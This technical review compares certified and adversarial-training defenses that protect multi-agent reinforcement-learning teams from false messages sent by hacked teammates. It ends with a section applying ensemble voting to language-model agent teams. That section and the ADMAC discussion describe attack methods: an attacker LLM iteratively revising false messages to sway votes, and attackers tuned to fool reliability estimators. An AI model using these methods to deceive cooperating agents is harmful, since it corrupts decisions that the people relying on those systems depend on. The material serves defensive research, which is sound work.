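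Anyone repeating the comparison in InventoryManager will need to decide whether to shuffle the messages. The preprint first describes shuffling them before adversarial training, so that a fixed set of hacked senders can represent every other set, but later states that neither rival policy used shuffling. Without shuffling, the agent could learn to ignore the input positions where false messages always appear, and then fail when other senders send them.

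### Classifying digits as a team

In the third task, nine agents identify a handwritten digit from 28 × 28 pixels. Each agent sees a 5 × 5 patch, shares what it has learned and moves five pixels in one of four directions. After five steps, the agents average their predictions. A single agent sees at most 125 of the 784 pixels, or about 16%, so it depends on the others.

Each message consists of 32 numbers that the agents' networks learned to produce. The attacker replaces C of the messages each agent receives and keeps the replacement values between −3 and 3 so that they don't stand out. A learned attacker trains its own message generator for 50 passes over the data.

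Under the learned attack, the ensemble with k = 2 remained much more accurate than the undefended team or adversarial training. It also did well when six of each agent's eight messages were random, even though only one of the 28 possible message pairs was clean. The number of clean pairs therefore can't explain the result. Random messages don't push all the contaminated pairs toward the same wrong answer, and the undefended team was already moderately robust to a few of them. Sun and colleagues reasonably conclude that the method can tolerate more false messages than the worst-case theory suggests when attacks are weak, but the test doesn't show that it can withstand six coordinated false messages.

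### Why one random pair already helped

Sun and colleagues also varied D, the number of subsets the agent evaluates, from all of them down to one. The return under attack fell as D fell, but even with D = 1 it was far above that of the undefended policy. An agent with D = 1 draws two messages at random and takes the action the base policy chooses, without a vote.

Training may explain part of this, because a policy that has seen only two messages at a time may have learned to rely more on its own sensors, so that a false message misleads it less. Drawing a new pair at each step also helps by itself. When two of eight messages are false, the undefended policy reads both false ones at every step, while the agent with D = 1 reads a pair with no false messages 54% of the time. On average, a quarter of the messages each policy reads are false, but the random draw concentrates the false messages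 in some steps and leaves the others with none.

The tests don't separate these two explanations, although a simple experiment could. The designer could run the base policy on contaminated pairs only and compare its return with the undefended policy's. A good return would mean that training on subsets had made the policy hard to mislead, while a collapse would mean that the benefit comes from the clean steps in between.

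The result at D = 1 also suggests how strong the attackers are. Suppose an agent's food is far to the north, beyond its sensors' range. Every clean pair leads the agent north, and a perfect attacker makes every contaminated pair lead it south. At D = 1, the agent takes 15 steps north for every 13 south, so it advances at about 7% of its normal speed, a net 14 steps in a 200-step episode. With five random pairs it advances at 14% of normal speed, with 25 pairs at 72%, and with all 28 at full speed.

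Against such an attacker, the agent with D = 1 would do little better than standing still. The actual agent did much better than the undefended one, so either its own sensors were useful or the attackers were far from perfect. Because the attackers may have been weak, the good results at small D are a poor basis for choosing D in a system that may face a stronger attacker.

As expected, a larger k raised the return when there was no attack and lowered it under attack. At C = 2, values of k above 2 still gave better results under attack than the rival policies, even though most subsets were contaminated. A designer who looked only at these returns might choose k = 3, where 20 of the 56 subsets are clean, and give up the range guarantee without noticing.

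### Poor results in a team of five

Yu and colleagues compared the ensemble with their own defense, ADMAC, which weights each message by its estimated reliability. They also tested adversarial training and TARMAC, a communication method with no defense. They used three tasks with five agents each. They trained five models for each setting, ran 500 episodes and measured how many steps the team needed.

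ADMAC did best. The ensemble gave some protection but performed badly without an attack, which lowered its overall results. Yu and colleagues attribute its poor performance without an attack to the loss of information that only one teammate has.

This seems at odds with the results of Sun and colleagues, who found that the ensemble made good use of honest messages. Both studies included a version of FoodCollector among their tasks. The size of the team of agents may explain much of the difference.

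In the version with five agents, an agent sends a message only when it finds another agent's food. Suppose one teammate has found the victim's food and the other three have nothing to report. If the base policy reads one message at a time, only one of its four runs receives the food's location. The other three runs receive the same history and an empty message, so they all choose the same search direction, which wins the vote three to one.

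Runs without information all vote the same way in this case, because identical inputs produce identical actions. The food therefore wins the vote only if the runs that include a report of it outnumber the runs that don't. With four messages read one at a time, at least three of the four teammates must have seen the food. With eight messages read in pairs, three of the eight are enough, because 18 of the 28 pairs then include a report.

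The larger team also had more time to build up this overlap. Each agent in the original task keeps a list of the latest messages, so sightings from different steps can add to the overlap. Yu and colleagues don't describe such a list for their version.

An agent could let runs with only empty messages abstain. One honest witness among eight senders would then be enough to guide the agent, but one liar would be too. The agent could still recognize this danger from the vote threshold, because one sender's seven pairs supply one vote fewer than a certificate requires. It could follow such a report when a mistake would do little harm and wait for a second witness otherwise.

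Another task, Treasure Hunt, is even harder to handle with a vote. Only the agent that owns a treasure knows where it is, but that agent cannot collect it and must guide a teammate there. An agent that reads its four messages one at a time may get four honest proposals to go to four different places. It then has no majority to follow, and it may keep turning back if the tie-breaking order changes its target as the directions change.

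The attack also went beyond what the certificate covers. Each message was falsified independently with probability p. With four messages, the method can guarantee a result against at most one false message, but at p = 0.3, one of the settings that Yu and colleagues used, an agent receives two or more at about 35% of steps. They don't state the subset size, k. If one of the four messages is false, most subsets are clean only when k = 1, because at k = 2 exactly half of the six pairs are clean.

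The results under attack therefore mix steps where the certificate could apply with steps where it could not. The clean results don't have this problem, and they are the more serious criticism. A team of five with exclusive information is an ordinary design, and the defense slows it down even when there is no attacker.

One weakness of ADMAC is that it depends on the accuracy of its reliability estimator. When Yu and colleagues replaced the estimator with a hypothetical one that was always right, the team did even better. They had trained the real estimator on random messages and on messages optimized to make the best action less likely. They tested it against four other attacks: added noise, the most damaging of ten random messages, and two methods that follow the gradient of the victim's network. None of these was an attacker trained over whole episodes against the finished defense. Such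 an attacker could search for false messages that the estimator rates as reliable, and ADMAC has no certified limit on the damage.

A fairer comparison would give each agent at least eight teammates, set k = 2 and test with one, two and three false messages. It should include one task in which several teammates usually know the same fact and another in which only one does. It would also need to include attackers trained separately against each defense.

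### Small changes to every message

MA3C, the defense that Yuan, Chen and colleagues propose, trains a team against an evolving population of 20 attackers. Each attacker may alter every message in the team, but only by a limited amount. To keep the population varied, the method compares how the team behaves under each attacker and favors attackers that cause different kinds of failure.

Yuan and colleagues included the ablated message ensemble among their baselines. It did fairly well under random noise in Hallway and in two battles from the video game StarCraft, but much worse against learned attackers. It did very badly in Gold Panner, a task they designed. One of three agents starts near a piece of gold and has to tell the other two where the gold is, since all three must load it together. They suspect that the ensemble drops the one useful message.

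Each agent in Gold Panner receives two messages. If it reads them one at a time, the agent that knows about the gold and the agent that doesn't get one vote each. If it reads both together, there is only one subset and no defense. The number of false messages, C, must be below half the number of messages received, n/2. That limit is 1 here, so the method cannot tolerate any false message in a team of three. One of the StarCraft battles also has three agents, an observer that starts near the enemy and two fighters that need to hear from it. The other has eleven agents, but the observer is again the one that detects the enemy at the start.

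These tasks show where the method shouldn't be used. They provide little evidence about its certificate, because an attacker that alters every message leaves no clean subset. Yuan and colleagues recognized this and also ran a test in which only some of the agents were attacked, and MA3C still did better.

MA3C also qualifies the earlier finding that adversarial training doesn't help. In Gold Panner, MA3C lost 7% of its performance to learned attackers that weren't used in its training, while a version that didn't keep its training attackers varied lost 21%. Training against many different attackers can work when the team is small and the changes to messages are limited. Sun and colleagues had alternated between training one agent and training one set of attackers, which could change messages to any valid value.

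CroMAC, the method for certifying small changes to every message, gets its guarantee by passing ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose one unit of the network calculates 2x − 3y, where x lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and y between 0.4 and 0.6. The result must then lie between 0 and 1. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range for the estimated value of each action. If turning left is worth between 4 and 9 and turning right between 6 and 7, the agent turns right, because its worst case is better.

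CroMAC's ranges widen as the allowed change ε grows. If a message may contain anything, the ranges become too wide to show which action has the highest value, so CroMAC cannot replace an ablated message ensemble against a few liars. CroMAC also bounds only the network's estimate of an action's value, and that estimate may be wrong. During training, Yuan and colleagues apply the disturbance to an encoding of the true state and train the encoding of the messages to match it, so the protection also depends on how closely the two encodings match.

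They say the ensemble performs poorly in complex scenarios. Their attacks alter every message by up to ε, so this result also falls outside the ensemble's guarantee. The same caution applies to tests with noisy channels, since noise can reach every message.

The table compares the tests with the largest number of false messages for which a clean majority is possible.

| Test | Messages received | What the attacker could change | Most false messages with a clean majority |
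|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, FoodCollector | 8 | Up to 3 messages to one agent | 2 (k = 2) |
| Sun and colleagues, InventoryManager | 9 | Up to 3 messages to one agent | 2 (k = 2) |
| Sun and colleagues, digits | 8 | Up to 6 messages to every agent | 2 (k = 2) |
| Yu and colleagues, three tasks | 4 | Each message with probability p | 1 (k = 1) |
| Yuan and colleagues, Gold Panner | 2 | Every message, by a limited amount | 0 |

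A designer who expects both small disturbances and a few liars could combine the two ideas for discrete actions. For each subset, the agent would use ranges to check that no change of up to ε could alter the base policy's choice, and it would count only the votes that pass. With n = 8, C = 2 and k = 2, an action with 14 such votes has at least one from a pair with no lies, only small disturbances. The base policy would have chosen the same action from the undisturbed messages, so the action is benign. Experiments would be needed to show whether enough votes pass both checks.

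### Teams of language models

None of these tests involves language models. RobustRAG, the defense that splits retrieved passages into groups, resembles ablated message ensembles because it also asks a model to answer from several separate sources and counts the answers. But agents in a discussion, unlike retrieved passages, react to one another, so they may repeat a lie or change their minds because of it.

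Other guarantees for language models rest on different assumptions. The masking method in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* certified robustness to changes of only a few tokens, while a hacked teammate can rewrite a message of several hundred. The filtering rule in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* has a threat model closer to this one, with at most F bad neighbors who can write anything. But it depends on scoring the answers, and a persuasive false answer may score well.

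One advantage of using a language model instead of a small policy is that it can read two messages or eight without retraining, so a designer can try several values of k in an afternoon. The designer still has to check that the model answers sensibly from a few messages and doesn't refuse or guess because the others are missing.

Running the model on every pair of messages takes a lot of compute. Suppose an agent has a 4,000-token history and eight messages of 500 tokens each. One undefended call reads 8,000 tokens, while 28 calls on pairs read 140,000. Processing the shared history once and reusing the result reduces the total to 32,000. Using five non-overlapping groups, which are enough for C = 2, brings this down further to 8,000 because the model reads each message only once, though it still has to write five answers instead of one.

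An agent's transcript normally includes everything its teammates have written. With fixed groups, the agent can instead keep five transcripts, each containing only one group's messages. If the same two teammates lie throughout, at least three transcripts never contain their messages. The agent can share its own tool results among all five, provided that no lie has influenced those results.

The answers must also be easy to compare. A choice among several suppliers or program versions can be voted on directly. So can a yes-or-no decision, but its certificate may exclude neither answer, so the designer should report how often the honest groups agree. Free text needs an extra step to decide which answers mean the same thing, and this step must not let one false message influence several groups.

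Language models usually generate text partly at random. Unless the agent fixes the random choices in advance, certification means only that the model could have given the same answer on honest messages, though perhaps rarely. Repeating each run with the same messages would show how often the model gives that answer.

A first test could use eight teammates who each hold part of the evidence for a multiple-choice question, with every important fact known to at least five of them. A second language model, acting as the attacker, would read the honest messages, write two false ones, see the five resulting votes and revise the false messages until further changes no longer moved the votes in its favor. The designer would compare the ensemble's answers with those of a single call that reads all eight messages and of an agent that reads none, then repeat the test with facts known to only one teammate.
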